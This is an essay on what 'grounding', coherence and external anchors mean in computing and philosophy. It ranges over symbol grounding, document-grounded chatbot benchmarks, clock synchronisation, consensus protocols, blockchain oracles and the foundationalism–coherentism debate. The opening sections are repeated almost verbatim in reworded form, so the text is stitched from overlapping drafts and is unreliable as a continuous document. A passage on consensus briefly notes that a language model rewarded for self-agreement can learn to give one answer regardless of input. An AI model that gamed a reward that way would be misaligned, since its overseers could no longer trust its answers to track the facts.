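# Grounding in computer science and the case for an anchor that agreement cannot revise

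## What grounding, coherence and an anchor mean in computing

In computing, a system is grounded when its outputs depend on the state of the world through some channel other than the outputs themselves. A weather station is grounded because it has a sensor in the air, so the temperature on its display rises when the air warms. A set of outputs is coherent when its members fit together, which anyone can judge without looking at the world. A forecast of snow, minus five degrees and icy roads for the same afternoon is coherent whether or not any snow falls.

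The distinction matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They learn mostly from text, and developers often check a model's answers against other answers from the same model or another one. Researchers disagree about whether such checks can replace contact with the facts. Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "grounding", which has at least four established uses.

### Four uses of one word

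Philosophers of artificial intelligence mostly use "grounding" to mean a link between symbols and things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) discussed symbol systems, which are programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can read meanings into such a program, as they do with the marks in a book. Harnad asked how the meanings could belong to the program itself.

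Harnad's illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would go from one unknown symbol to the next, on what he calls a merry-go-round. This is very hard, but codebreakers manage something close to it with ancient languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in this position.

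Defenders of symbolic AI, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad thought that finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed a system built up from the senses. It would keep analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another, and it would learn filters that keep only the features separating horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" then names whatever passes the filter, and the system can learn further words from descriptions. Much later, Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* put the number of words that a learner must acquire directly as low as about 1,000, since definitions can supply the rest.

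Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this solution is incomplete. Tying a word to a stored sensory pattern links one representation to another, but doesn't explain how the pattern comes to be about horses. They use "referential grounding" only for the link to the horse itself, and whether models trained only on text have it is disputed. Even with referential grounding, a statement can be false. A speaker who knows exactly what "horse" refers to can still say, wrongly, that there is one in the garden.

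Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" in another sense. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use it for the work two people do to establish that one has understood the other. In a recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the last words ("have a car?"), he confirms, and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he first uttered it. A contribution needs a presentation and an acceptance, and it is complete when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

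In another of their examples, one speaker reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first confirms it, and the second says thanks. The repetition would catch a misheard digit, but not one that the first speaker had copied down wrongly. In that case, the two would understand each other perfectly but have the number of the wrong book.

Chatbot developers usually call an answer grounded if the documents given to the model support it. Their software searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, beside the user's question. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) defines groundedness as support from the supplied text, regardless of what the model already knows. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built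 at Google on the same idea. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Three other language models judge each response, which fails if any informative claim in it lacks support.

The rule holds even when outside knowledge contradicts the document. If a company's report misprints its revenue, a response passes if it repeats the misprint and fails if it gives the true figure. This is right for many purposes. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract, for example, wants to know what is in it. The user can trace the answer to a source, but the source may be false. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that retrieval is not grounding in Harnad's sense, because it only supplies more text.

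## What grounding, coherence and an anchor mean in computing

In computing, a system is grounded when its outputs depend on the state of the world through some channel other than the outputs themselves. A weather station is grounded because it has a sensor in the air, so the temperature on its display rises when the air warms. Outputs are coherent when they fit together, which anyone can judge without looking at the world. A forecast of snow, minus five degrees and icy roads for the same afternoon is coherent whether or not any snow falls.

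The distinction matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They learn mostly from text, and developers often check a model's answers against other answers from the same model or a different one. Researchers disagree about whether such checks can replace checking answers against the facts. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, because "grounding" has at least four established uses.

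### Four uses of one word

Philosophers of artificial intelligence mostly use "grounding" to mean a link between symbols and things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) wrote about symbol systems, which are programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can read meanings into such a program, as they do with the marks in a book. Harnad asked how the meanings could belong to the program itself.

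Harnad illustrates this with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who tries to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone goes from one unknown symbol to the next, on what he calls a merry-go-round. This is very hard, but codebreakers manage something close to it with ancient languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is close to that position.

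Defenders of symbolic AI, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad thought that finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed a system that builds upward from the senses. It would keep analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It would also learn filters that keep only the features separating horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" then names whatever passes the filter, and the system can learn further words from descriptions. Harnad's much later *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* put the number of words that a learner must acquire directly as low as about 1,000, since definitions can supply the rest of the dictionary.

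Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this solution is incomplete. It ties a word such as "horse" to a stored sensory pattern, but that pattern is another representation, and how it comes to be about horses still needs explaining. They use "referential grounding" only for the link to the horse itself, and researchers dispute whether models trained only on text have it. Even a complete explanation of that link would not settle whether a statement is true, because a speaker who knows exactly what "horse" refers to can still wrongly say that there is one in the garden.

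Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" in a different sense. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use it for the work two people do to establish that one has understood the other. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the last words ("have a car?"), and he confirms them before she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet managed to ask it. A contribution needs a presentation and an acceptance, and it succeeds when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

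Elsewhere in the same work, one speaker reads out a book's identification number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first confirms it, and the second says thanks. The repetition would reveal a misheard digit, but if the first speaker had copied a digit down wrongly, the two would still confirm the number and agree on the wrong book.

Engineers who work with language use the word "grounding" more loosely. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) found that researchers in the field use it for any link from text to data or to another medium. For chatbots, the link is usually to documents. Software searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, along with the user's question. Developers call the answer grounded if those passages support it. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025)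 judges groundedness solely by whether the supplied text supports the answer, regardless of what the model learned in training.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at Google on the same idea. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Three language models judge the responses, and a response fails if any informative claim in it lacks support. This applies even when outside knowledge contradicts the document. If a company's report misprints its revenue, a response that repeats the misprint passes and one that substitutes the true figure fails. For many purposes this is right, since a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in that contract. The reader can trace the answer to its source, but the source may be false. *What General Intelligence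 Requires* (2026) adds that retrieval is not grounding in Harnad's perceptual sense, because it only supplies more text.

Test results also suggest that fidelity to a document and knowledge of the world are separate skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) scored models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.9% on the document task and 30.7% on factual questions answered from memory, while OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% and 57.1%. The question sets differ in difficulty, so a model's scores on the two tasks can't be compared directly. But Gemini did better than o3 on the first task and worse on the second, which is hard to explain if both tasks measure a single skill.

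Scores like these rest on "ground truth", the reference answers that a test treats as correct. For questions about pictures, Cheng and colleagues had people write a list of facts for each image, and an automated judge compared each response with the list. One list gives 1949 as the year a Mexican locomotive was introduced. A model that dated the engine to 1945 failed, and it would have failed even if the list had been wrong. The judge also makes errors. When it reported a contradiction, human annotators had found one in only about 63% of cases.

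A reference answer provides a standard that the model's own opinion cannot shift. But Quigley and Maynard (2026) point out in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* that a model that did well on a fixed set of questions can fail when the wording or context changes slightly. They propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an audit. Their example is a robot told to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl. The auditor asks whether the robot still finds the mug in different light, whether it can handle "behind the bowl" in a new kitchen, and whether its internal states took their present form because they led to success at such tasks. On this view, grounding comes in degrees and is relative to a task.

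The broad definition of grounding, dependence on how things are through a separate channel, includes part of each of the four uses, but it doesn't specify which things. For example, a chatbot with a retrieved file depends on the file, and on the world only to the extent that the file does.

### Coherence, agreement and anchors

Coherence is how well a set of statements or outputs fit together. They must at least not contradict one another, and most people who use the term also expect them to support one another. Agreement is a match between outputs or opinions, such as several answers from one model, the answers of several models, or the views of a model and its user. Coherence and agreement can each occur without the other. Two novelists can write coherent accounts of the same invented murder and disagree about who did it, while ten copies of a model can agree on a proof that contradicts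 itself.

An anchor is a part of a system that the parties it constrains cannot change just by agreeing to. The rules of a chess tournament are an anchor for two players because the players cannot agree to change them, even though the organisers can. An anchor need not be true. A file of answers that no model can edit is an anchor for those models even if some of the answers are wrong. A reliable source of facts is not necessarily an anchor, since a committee with a good thermometer can vote to ignore it.

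### Clocks that agree and are wrong

Computer clocks make these differences measurable. A computer keeps time by counting the oscillations of a quartz crystal, and if the crystal vibrates slightly too fast, the clock gains time. Frei, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *G-SINC*, distinguish two remedies. In internal synchronisation, computers adjust their clocks to one another, for instance to an average. In external synchronisation, they adjust to an independent source, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's time standard, which they receive from navigation satellites such as GPS.

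Suppose that computers A, B and C all show the right time at midnight and all run fast by 50 parts per million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at the next true midnight each clock is 86,400 × 0.00005 = 4.32 seconds ahead. Such clocks are poor but plausible. Frei and colleagues put the error of a relatively cheap quartz oscillator at under 20 parts per million, or around 1.7 seconds a day.

During the day the three computers exchange messages. A notes its clock reading as it sends a message, B replies with its own reading, and A notes when the reply arrives. A assumes that each leg took half of the round trip and calculates the difference between the two clocks. Both clocks are 4.32 seconds ahead of true time, so the result is zero. Any error the clocks share drops out of the subtraction, leaving only the occasional millisecond of difference between them, which the computers can correct.

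A more sophisticated exchange of messages would do no better. A second network could have perfect clocks but messages that travel 50 parts per million more slowly, so that a trip of 100 milliseconds takes 100.005. Every timestamp would be identical in the two networks. The computers have only the timestamps, so they cannot calculate which network they are in. Someone who knew the exact length of the cables and the speed of the signal could tell, but that knowledge would come from outside the timestamps, and real travel times vary by far more than 0.005 milliseconds.

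*Gradient Clock Synchronization with Practically Constant Local Skew* (Lenzen, 2025) gives the general relation between G, the largest gap between any two clocks, and T, the largest gap between any clock and true time. G is at most 2T, because two clocks that are each within T of true time are furthest apart when one is ahead by T and the other is behind by T. But a small G does not imply a small T. In the example, G stays below 0.001 seconds while T is 4.32 seconds after one day and 8.64 seconds after two. Lenzen notes that no algorithm can guarantee any bound on T without an external reference.

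Comparing the clocks with one another more often does not correct their drift from UTC either. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) distinguishes offset, the gap between two clocks at one moment, from drift, the difference in their rates. If two clocks are each off by up to 20 parts per million and compare readings every 20 milliseconds, drift can open a gap of at most 0.8 microseconds between comparisons. That limit applies to the gap between the clocks, and A, B and C all drift from UTC at 50 parts per million while staying in step with one another.

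Voting can make a correct clock wrong. Frei and colleagues describe the classic Lynch-Welch algorithm, in which each computer discards the highest and lowest readings and moves to the midpoint of the rest. For example, four clocks might use this rule at true midnight, when A, B and C are ahead by 4.320, 4.320 and 4.321 seconds and a newcomer, D, is exactly right. The rule discards D's reading as the lowest and C's as the highest, so D's clock moves 4.32 seconds ahead of the true time. The algorithm keeps the clocks close to one another as long as fewer than a third are faulty, but here three of the four are faulty, all in the same direction.

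That last condition matters a great deal. If some clocks ran fast and others slow, their average would usually be closer to the true time than a typical clock in the group. The errors of such clocks are independent, meaning that they do not tend to occur together. But temperature, supply voltage and ageing all affect a crystal's rate, and machines in one overheated room share at least the temperature.

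If A is given a satellite receiver, the first reading will reveal the error. UTC is an anchor for these computers because no number of messages among them will change it. The bodies that maintain UTC can still revise it, and they occasionally insert a leap second, which is one reason even an atomic clock cannot work out UTC by itself.

The reference can also fail. Attackers can jam or forge satellite signals, and time servers at the top of a hierarchy pass a bad reading down to every machine below. Frei and colleagues designed G-SINC for such cases, and in their simulations the servers stayed within 2 milliseconds of one another after a year without any reference. Cheap quartz clocks that all ran 20 parts per million fast would by then be ten and a half minutes ahead of UTC. Agreement still lets the servers detect when one satellite receiver departs from the rest. Accurate UTC matters for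 a timestamp on a bank transfer, but some tasks need only agreement. Neighbouring circuits on a chip must keep in step with each other, and Lenzen observes that accurate UTC is usually not crucial there.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training begins with text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this process running over hundreds of billions of words. Jacovi and colleagues note that it favours plausible text and does not directly aim at factual accuracy, although the model also acquires much knowledge of the world. The model's prior is what it tends to answer after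 this training, and how confidently. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward can come from people's ratings, from a majority vote among the model's own answers, or from a verifier, which is a program, model or person that scores an answer against something other than the system's own assessment of it. Suppose a model tries a sum sixteen times and gets 42 eleven times and 41 five times, and 41 is correct. A verifier with the correct answer rewards the answers of 41, so training makes 41 more likely, whereas a majority vote rewards 42 and makes the wrong answer more likely.

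## The view that something outside the system must be fixed

A verifier that holds the answer 41 can correct a model that mostly answers 42, but somebody had to supply that answer. If asked why 41 is right, that person might cite a textbook, and a sceptic can then ask why anyone should trust the textbook. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons. Many, from Aristotle onwards, have argued that the regress must end in beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs.

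### The regress argument

A belief is justified when there is good reason to think it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces the argument with someone who expects a man named Fred to die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but who admits when questioned that the cancer is only a hunch. The hunch is no reason to believe that Fred has cancer, so the belief that he has cancer is no reason to expect his death. In general, one belief can justify another only if it is itself justified.

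Suppose belief A rests on belief B. B needs justification, and if B gets it from C, then C needs justification too. In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Laurence BonJour (1978) listed four ways this could turn out. The chain may go on forever, with a new belief at every step. It may circle back, so that a belief appears among its own supports. It may stop at a belief that has no justification. Or it may stop at a belief whose justification does not come from other beliefs. Philosophers call this last kind of belief basic, and foundationalism is the view that all other justified beliefs depend on basic ones.

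Foundationalists argue for basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs, by ruling out the alternatives. A finite mind cannot work through an endless chain of reasons. In a circle, each belief would have to be justified before it could become justified. A chain that stops at an unsupported belief is no better than a hunch. So if anyone has justified beliefs, some beliefs are basic.

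Critics have challenged most of these steps. Infinitists such as Peter Klein reply that people hold infinitely many beliefs (that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on), and that a person could always supply a further reason. Coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain, and hold that a belief is justified by its place in a whole set of beliefs. A radical sceptic can accept the argument and conclude that nobody has justified beliefs.

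Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there must be a stopping point, which could be inside the believer. Typical examples of basic beliefs are that one feels tired or has a headache. Basic beliefs also don't have to be certain. BonJour noted that a basic belief needs only enough justification to support others, and many foundationalists accept that basic beliefs can be false. It takes another argument to show that the stopping point must be an anchor outside the people who rely on it.

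### Peirce's demand for something external

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), gave an argument of this kind without relying on the regress. He thought an inquiry needs only premises that nobody actually doubts, even if someone could doubt them. Because he held that inquiry begins with a real doubt and ends when that doubt ends, he judged ways of settling belief by whether the beliefs stay settled.

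The simplest way is tenacity, which means holding on to a belief and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because anyone who practises it meets others who think differently, and sooner or later suspects that their opinions are as good as his own.

A state can instead impose one set of beliefs on everybody. Peirce thought this method of authority far more successful, and credited it with the great stone buildings of Egypt and Siam. But no state can regulate every opinion, and some citizens will notice that people in other countries and other centuries have believed other things, and realise that their own beliefs depend on where they grew up.

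Even when people discuss a question freely, accidents of upbringing shape what they conclude. In what Peirce called the a priori method, people talk until they settle on whatever seems agreeable to reason. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, but somebody else might prefer Kepler's scheme of regular solids. Peirce compared the results to taste, which follows fashion.

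With all three methods, the beliefs people settle on depend on the people. Peirce concluded that those who notice this will go on doubting until they find a method that ties belief to an "external permanency", or "something upon which our thinking has no effect". He proposed science, which assumes that real things exist whatever anyone thinks, and that they affect the senses by regular laws, so that anyone with enough experience and reasoning would reach the same conclusion. Private revelation does not qualify, because the external thing must be able to affect everybody.

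Peirce added that science is the only one of the four methods that people can apply wrongly. A state that imposes a doctrine cannot fail by its own test, because the only test is what the state thinks. Similarly, a majority vote among a model's samples can never be wrong if the most common answer counts as correct.

Peirce admitted that science cannot prove that real things exist, since its method assumes that they do. His defence was partly that practising science does not make people doubt its method, whereas practising the other methods does make people doubt them. A further difficulty is that the permanent thing is the world, but people argue using statements about the world. An astronomer's record of Mars's position may contain a mistake, even though the planet's orbit does not depend on what astronomers think.

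### Neurath and Schlick on reports of observation

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, argued about such notes in the early 1930s. Its members called them protocol sentences, and Rudolf Carnap, a member, held that they need no verification. In *Protocol Sentences*, Otto Neurath (1932) objected that they are factual statements like any others, so scientists may have to drop them.

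Neurath imagined a scholar, Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. Kalon records with his left hand that at 3:16 he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird. At least one report must be discarded, though there may be no way to tell which. Neurath thought that a clash between a report and the rest of science was no different in principle. Scientists can discard the report or keep it and change the laws.

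Neurath did not think it mattered who made a report. He described a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and facts that scientists already accept. Someone puts in a new report, and a bell rings if there is a contradiction. The users must then replace the report or rebuild the machine, much as the sailors in his best-known image must rebuild their ship on the open sea.

Moritz Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, agreed that written reports are fallible, since an observer may lie or hallucinate and a printer may make a mistake. But he thought that views like Neurath's left no test of truth except the agreement of statements with one another. By that test, a fairy tale that never contradicted itself would be as true as a work of history or a chemistry textbook. If the tale conflicted with observations, its author could reject the observations and keep the tale.

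Schlick also pointed out that there is more than one way to remove a contradiction. Suppose a file contains three statements: the bridge is open, lorries cross the bridge whenever it is open, and no lorries are crossing it. They cannot all be true, but deleting any one of them leaves a consistent file. The three possible files contradict one another.

When statements conflict, one could keep whichever require the fewest changes elsewhere. Schlick objected that this rule ignores where statements come from, and that without knowing their origins, nobody could tell a serious report from a joke or a lie. He likewise argued that people accept a widely reported fact of geography without checking it because they know how such reports usually come about, not because of the sheer number of people who agree.

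Neurath could have replied that his machine sorts reports made by actual observers, and that nobody has observed the events of a fairy tale. But that reply depends on where the statements came from, which was Schlick's point.

Schlick's fixed points were momentary experiences, which he expressed in phrases such as "Here now blue". He argued that nobody can understand such a phrase without attending to the colour, and that anyone who attends to it already knows the phrase is true. He would keep his own observations even if every book and teacher agreed with one another and contradicted what he saw.

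But the certainty lasts only for the moment. A written statement that M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934 is a hypothesis like any other. Schlick accepted this, and wrote that science leads to its fixed points but does not rest on them. A laboratory can store only the written record, which Neurath allowed scientists to drop. The experience is also private, whereas Peirce wanted something that could affect everyone.

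### The isolation objection

Philosophers now discuss Schlick's complaint as two objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states the isolation objection as a question: if coherence depends only on what goes on inside a system, how can coherence alone be any guide to truth and reality? The alternative systems objection is that for each coherent system there could be others equally coherent but incompatible with it.

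To state the isolation objection more precisely, let S be a set of statements and let C(S) be a measure of its coherence that depends only on S. Suppose two possible worlds differ in some fact, but people hold the same S in both. C(S) is then the same in both worlds, so it cannot show which one is actual. The computers with fast clocks had the same problem, because two different networks could produce identical timestamps.

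This is an objection to relying on coherence alone. If several people's statements about a road accident agree, their agreement may be good evidence of what happened, but only because each of them saw it.

### Three computing designs with the same structure

Engineers face a similar problem when they build systems whose parts must check or agree with one another. This comparison is only an analogy, and neither the philosophers nor the engineers drew it.

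When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the key with a digital signature. To verify this signature, the browser needs the authority's own key, which usually comes in another certificate signed by a higher authority. The chain ends in a root certificate, which the owner signed with its own key. That signature shows only that the owner has the key, so anyone can make a root. The browser trusts a particular root because the maker of the browser or operating system put it on a list in advance.

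Nothing in the chain supports the root. The maker of the list may have good reasons for including it, such as an audit of the authority, but those reasons are not signatures and the browser does not check them. The list is an anchor for the websites, which cannot get onto it by vouching for one another, but not for its maker, who can edit it. It also does not guarantee that a certificate is truthful. Thieves who steal a root's key can sign a certificate for a fake bank, and every signature in the chain will be valid.

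In distributed consensus, several computers must settle on one value even if some of them fail. All working computers must choose the same value, and each must eventually choose. A program that always answers 0 meets both requirements without reading any input, and a language model rewarded for agreeing with itself can likewise learn to give the same answer whatever the input. The usual definition therefore includes a validity condition. In one common version, if all the working computers start with the same value, they must choose that value.

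Suppose that four computers each read their own thermometer in a tank, and each starts with 1 if its thermometer shows more than 80 degrees and with 0 otherwise. When all four start with 1, validity requires them to choose 1, so a program that always answers 0 fails. But validity only relates the result to the inputs. If the tank is at 85 degrees and all four thermometers read ten degrees low, every computer starts with 0 and they all choose 0, which meets every condition of the definition even though the tank is overheating.

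A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. In the basic design, each node runs every transaction and accepts only results that match its own. This works well for questions that nodes can answer from the record alone, such as how many coins an account holds. Schlick made a similar exception for pure geometry, whose statements need only fit the axioms.

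An insurance contract on a blockchain might pay a farmer if wheat falls below 200 dollars a tonne. The blockchain's nodes cannot each look up the price while they run the contract, because they might find different figures and their records would no longer match. Instead, a service called an oracle writes a price into a transaction and signs it. The nodes can check that the signature is the oracle's, but they cannot check that the price is correct.

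A vote among the nodes would not solve this oracle problem. The nodes would agree on a number, but it would track the price only if enough voters had checked a market, and then the information would come from the market. If the system pays voters for matching the majority, each voter does best by predicting what the others will report. A group with most of the votes could report 150 dollars while wheat sells for 220, and every node would record that false price and pay the farmer.

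### Sellars's dilemma

A root list, a thermometer and a price feed all give a system input from outside. The main objection to foundationalism is that no such input can provide the foundation that foundationalists need. Philosophers name the objection after the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, although BonJour, who stated it clearly in 1978, only suspected that it was in Sellars's work.

A weather station shows the difficulty. Its sensor might produce 0.2 volts. The voltage is not a claim, so it cannot be false, but for the same reason it cannot by itself support a statement about the weather. Software can use a calibration table to convert it into the statement that the air is at 20 degrees. That statement can support a forecast, but it needs support of its own, because it will be wrong if the sensor has aged or the table is for a different sensor model.

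BonJour made the argument about experience. Suppose a direct awareness of a red book justifies the belief that the book is red. If the awareness includes the claim that the book is red, it needs justification as much as the belief does. If it includes no claim, it needs no justification, but it is hard to see how it gives anyone a reason to believe anything. BonJour thought that a state halfway between the two would not help, because the claim that lets a state support a belief also makes the state need support.

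He also had a more general argument. If basic beliefs are trustworthy because they have some feature F, a person who relies on one needs justification for believing both that it has F and that beliefs with F are very likely to be true. At least one of these premises depends on experience, so the supposedly basic belief rests on another empirical belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument would also defeat coherentism. If F is membership in a coherent system, believers need prior justification for thinking that their system is coherent and that coherence makes beliefs likely to be true.

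BonJour at first looked to coherentism for a way out, and defended a version that required a system to include beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference, and that the system itself counts as likely to be true. He hoped that this would secure input from the world. But by the time of *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he had concluded that it secured only a "semblance" of input, because any number of rival systems could include the statement that they contain such beliefs. He had once replied that people must actually hold and apply the system, but he came to see that checking this requires direct awareness of one's own beliefs, which a coherentist cannot appeal to.

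BonJour still expected coherence to play a large part in the correct theory. The philosopher Zalabardo notes that BonJour changed sides because he had decided that some objections to coherentism were fatal, not because he had come to think better of direct experience. He therefore needed an answer to his own dilemma.

In *BonJour's Internalist Foundationalism and Epistemic Virtues*, Karaca (2023) sets out BonJour's eventual answer, which is that having a conscious experience includes being aware of its content. This awareness cannot be mistaken because it is part of what makes the experience the one it is. A person can therefore compare a description, such as "a red patch on the left", with the experience and see whether it fits. The awareness is not a claim, but it gives the person a reason to accept a description that fits.

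Michael Bergmann objected that nobody can compare two things without judging that each has certain features, and those judgements would need justification. BonJour answered that the experience itself guides the recognition of a fit, and that this recognition is not a separate judgement. Karaca objects that fit comes in degrees. How closely a description must match the experience depends on the person's other beliefs, so the belief that the patch is red is not basic.

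Other foundationalists answer the dilemma differently. Richard Fumerton agrees that awareness of a pain does not by itself justify the belief that one is in pain. The person must also be aware of the thought "I am in pain" and of the match between the thought and the pain. *Theory of Knowledge* gives another reply, that an experience can represent something without needing justification, because representing is not asserting. For example, a photograph of a red book represents the book without asserting anything.

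David Armstrong's solution is easier to apply to machines. He argued that a belief that rests on no other belief can be knowledge if a law-like connection ensures that the person holds it only when it is true, as a good thermometer shows 20 degrees only when the air is at 20 degrees. The person need not know about the connection. BonJour objected that a person who didn't know about it would have no reason of his own to trust the belief, although an observer who did know could use him as an instrument.

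This objection matters less for a computer. A weather station can be grounded without evidence of its own reliability. The people who read its display do need such evidence, and they can get some by taking a second thermometer to the same field, though that thermometer may also be faulty.

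## The view that coherence can lead to truth

Two thermometers that show the same temperature are usually better evidence than one. Coherentists build on cases like this, and many hold that beliefs which support one another are likely to be true as well as justified. Most modern coherentists think a statement is true when it matches the facts, not when it coheres with other statements, so they have to explain why coherence should be a sign of truth.

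### BonJour's coherence theory

Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is one of the fullest defences of coherentism, a view he later gave up. Like other coherentists, he held that a belief is justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs, and he set out what makes such a system coherent.

BonJour required more than consistency for coherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his five criteria. A coherent system contains no contradictions and few beliefs that its other beliefs make improbable. It has many strong inferential links, does not split into unconnected parts, and leaves few anomalies unexplained. BonJour said little about how to weigh these criteria, so if one system has more links and another has fewer anomalies, his criteria do not determine which is more coherent.

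Observation enters BonJour's theory through the spontaneous beliefs it requires. For example, someone glances at a desk and at once believes that a roughly rectangular book of a particular shade of red is lying there. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes BonJour's description of such beliefs as "caused from outside the system" but justified only from within it. The book causes the belief, and the person's other beliefs justify it: that this one arose spontaneously, that it is a visual belief about an ordinary object in good light, and that such beliefs have usually turned out true.

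Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, a system must count some observational beliefs as likely to be true. This excludes an author who protects a fairy tale by rejecting every observation. As Lindberg (1993) explains in *The Concept of a Metajustification in the Epistemology of Laurence BonJour*, BonJour then had to connect this kind of coherence to truth as a match with reality. He argued that unchosen observations keep arriving and would probably disrupt a system that misdescribed the world. If a system admits them and still stays coherent and stable for a long time, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

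A sceptic can explain the same stability by a demon who feeds people consistent illusions. BonJour thought this explanation less likely even before considering any evidence, but no observation could confirm that judgement. Susan Haack objected that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. If a system need only include the belief that its spontaneous beliefs are reliable, the requirement fails because rival systems can include that belief too, as BonJour later conceded. If the world must cause those spontaneous beliefs, then justification depends on more than how beliefs fit together. The second reading is more useful to engineers because a system that satisfies it is grounded.

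### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

Donald Davidson tried to reach a similar conclusion from what it takes to have beliefs at all. The blog post *Davidson and coherence* (2012) quotes his 1983 outline of the argument. He argued that most of a person's beliefs must be true, so there is a legitimate presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with most of the rest.

His reason comes from how people interpret one another. Suppose a traveller hears a stranger say the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. The traveller guesses that the sentence means "it is raining", which assumes that the stranger is usually right about the weather. If the traveller assumed that the stranger was usually wrong, the rain would give no clue to the meaning. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter*, a university course page, calls this assumption of usual correctness the principle of charity.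 After using it to understand most of the stranger's sentences, the traveller can pick out the occasional mistake.

The traveller and the stranger could share the same errors and still understand each other perfectly. Davidson replied to this objection by imagining an interpreter who knows everything and uses the same method. This interpreter would have to find the stranger mostly right by correct standards. Critics answer that the argument assumes the interpreter would succeed, when the method might fail if the stranger's beliefs were mostly false.

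Even if Davidson was right, "most beliefs" includes a vast number of dull ones, such as that rain is wet and that cups hold tea. A person could be right about all of those and wrong about every disputed question. The argument also depends on a link between beliefs and their typical causes, so it does not show that coherence would be a guide to truth without that link. Davidson wrote in 1987 that he would no longer describe the project as showing how coherence yields a match with reality.

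### What agreement between witnesses is worth

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that a story can become highly probable when several unreliable witnesses tell it independently, because witnesses who were wrong would be unlikely to tell the same story.

Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each witness is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

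If the second witness only copies the first, the two always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at 70%. If the second copies half the time and looks for himself the other half, agreement raises it only to about 75%. The benefit also depends on how good each witness is alone:

| Each witness is right | Two independent witnesses agree | Five independent witnesses agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 99% |
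| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 31% | 12% |

However many witnesses agree, their agreement is no evidence for their answer if each is only as accurate as a coin flip, and it is evidence for the opposite answer if they are usually wrong.

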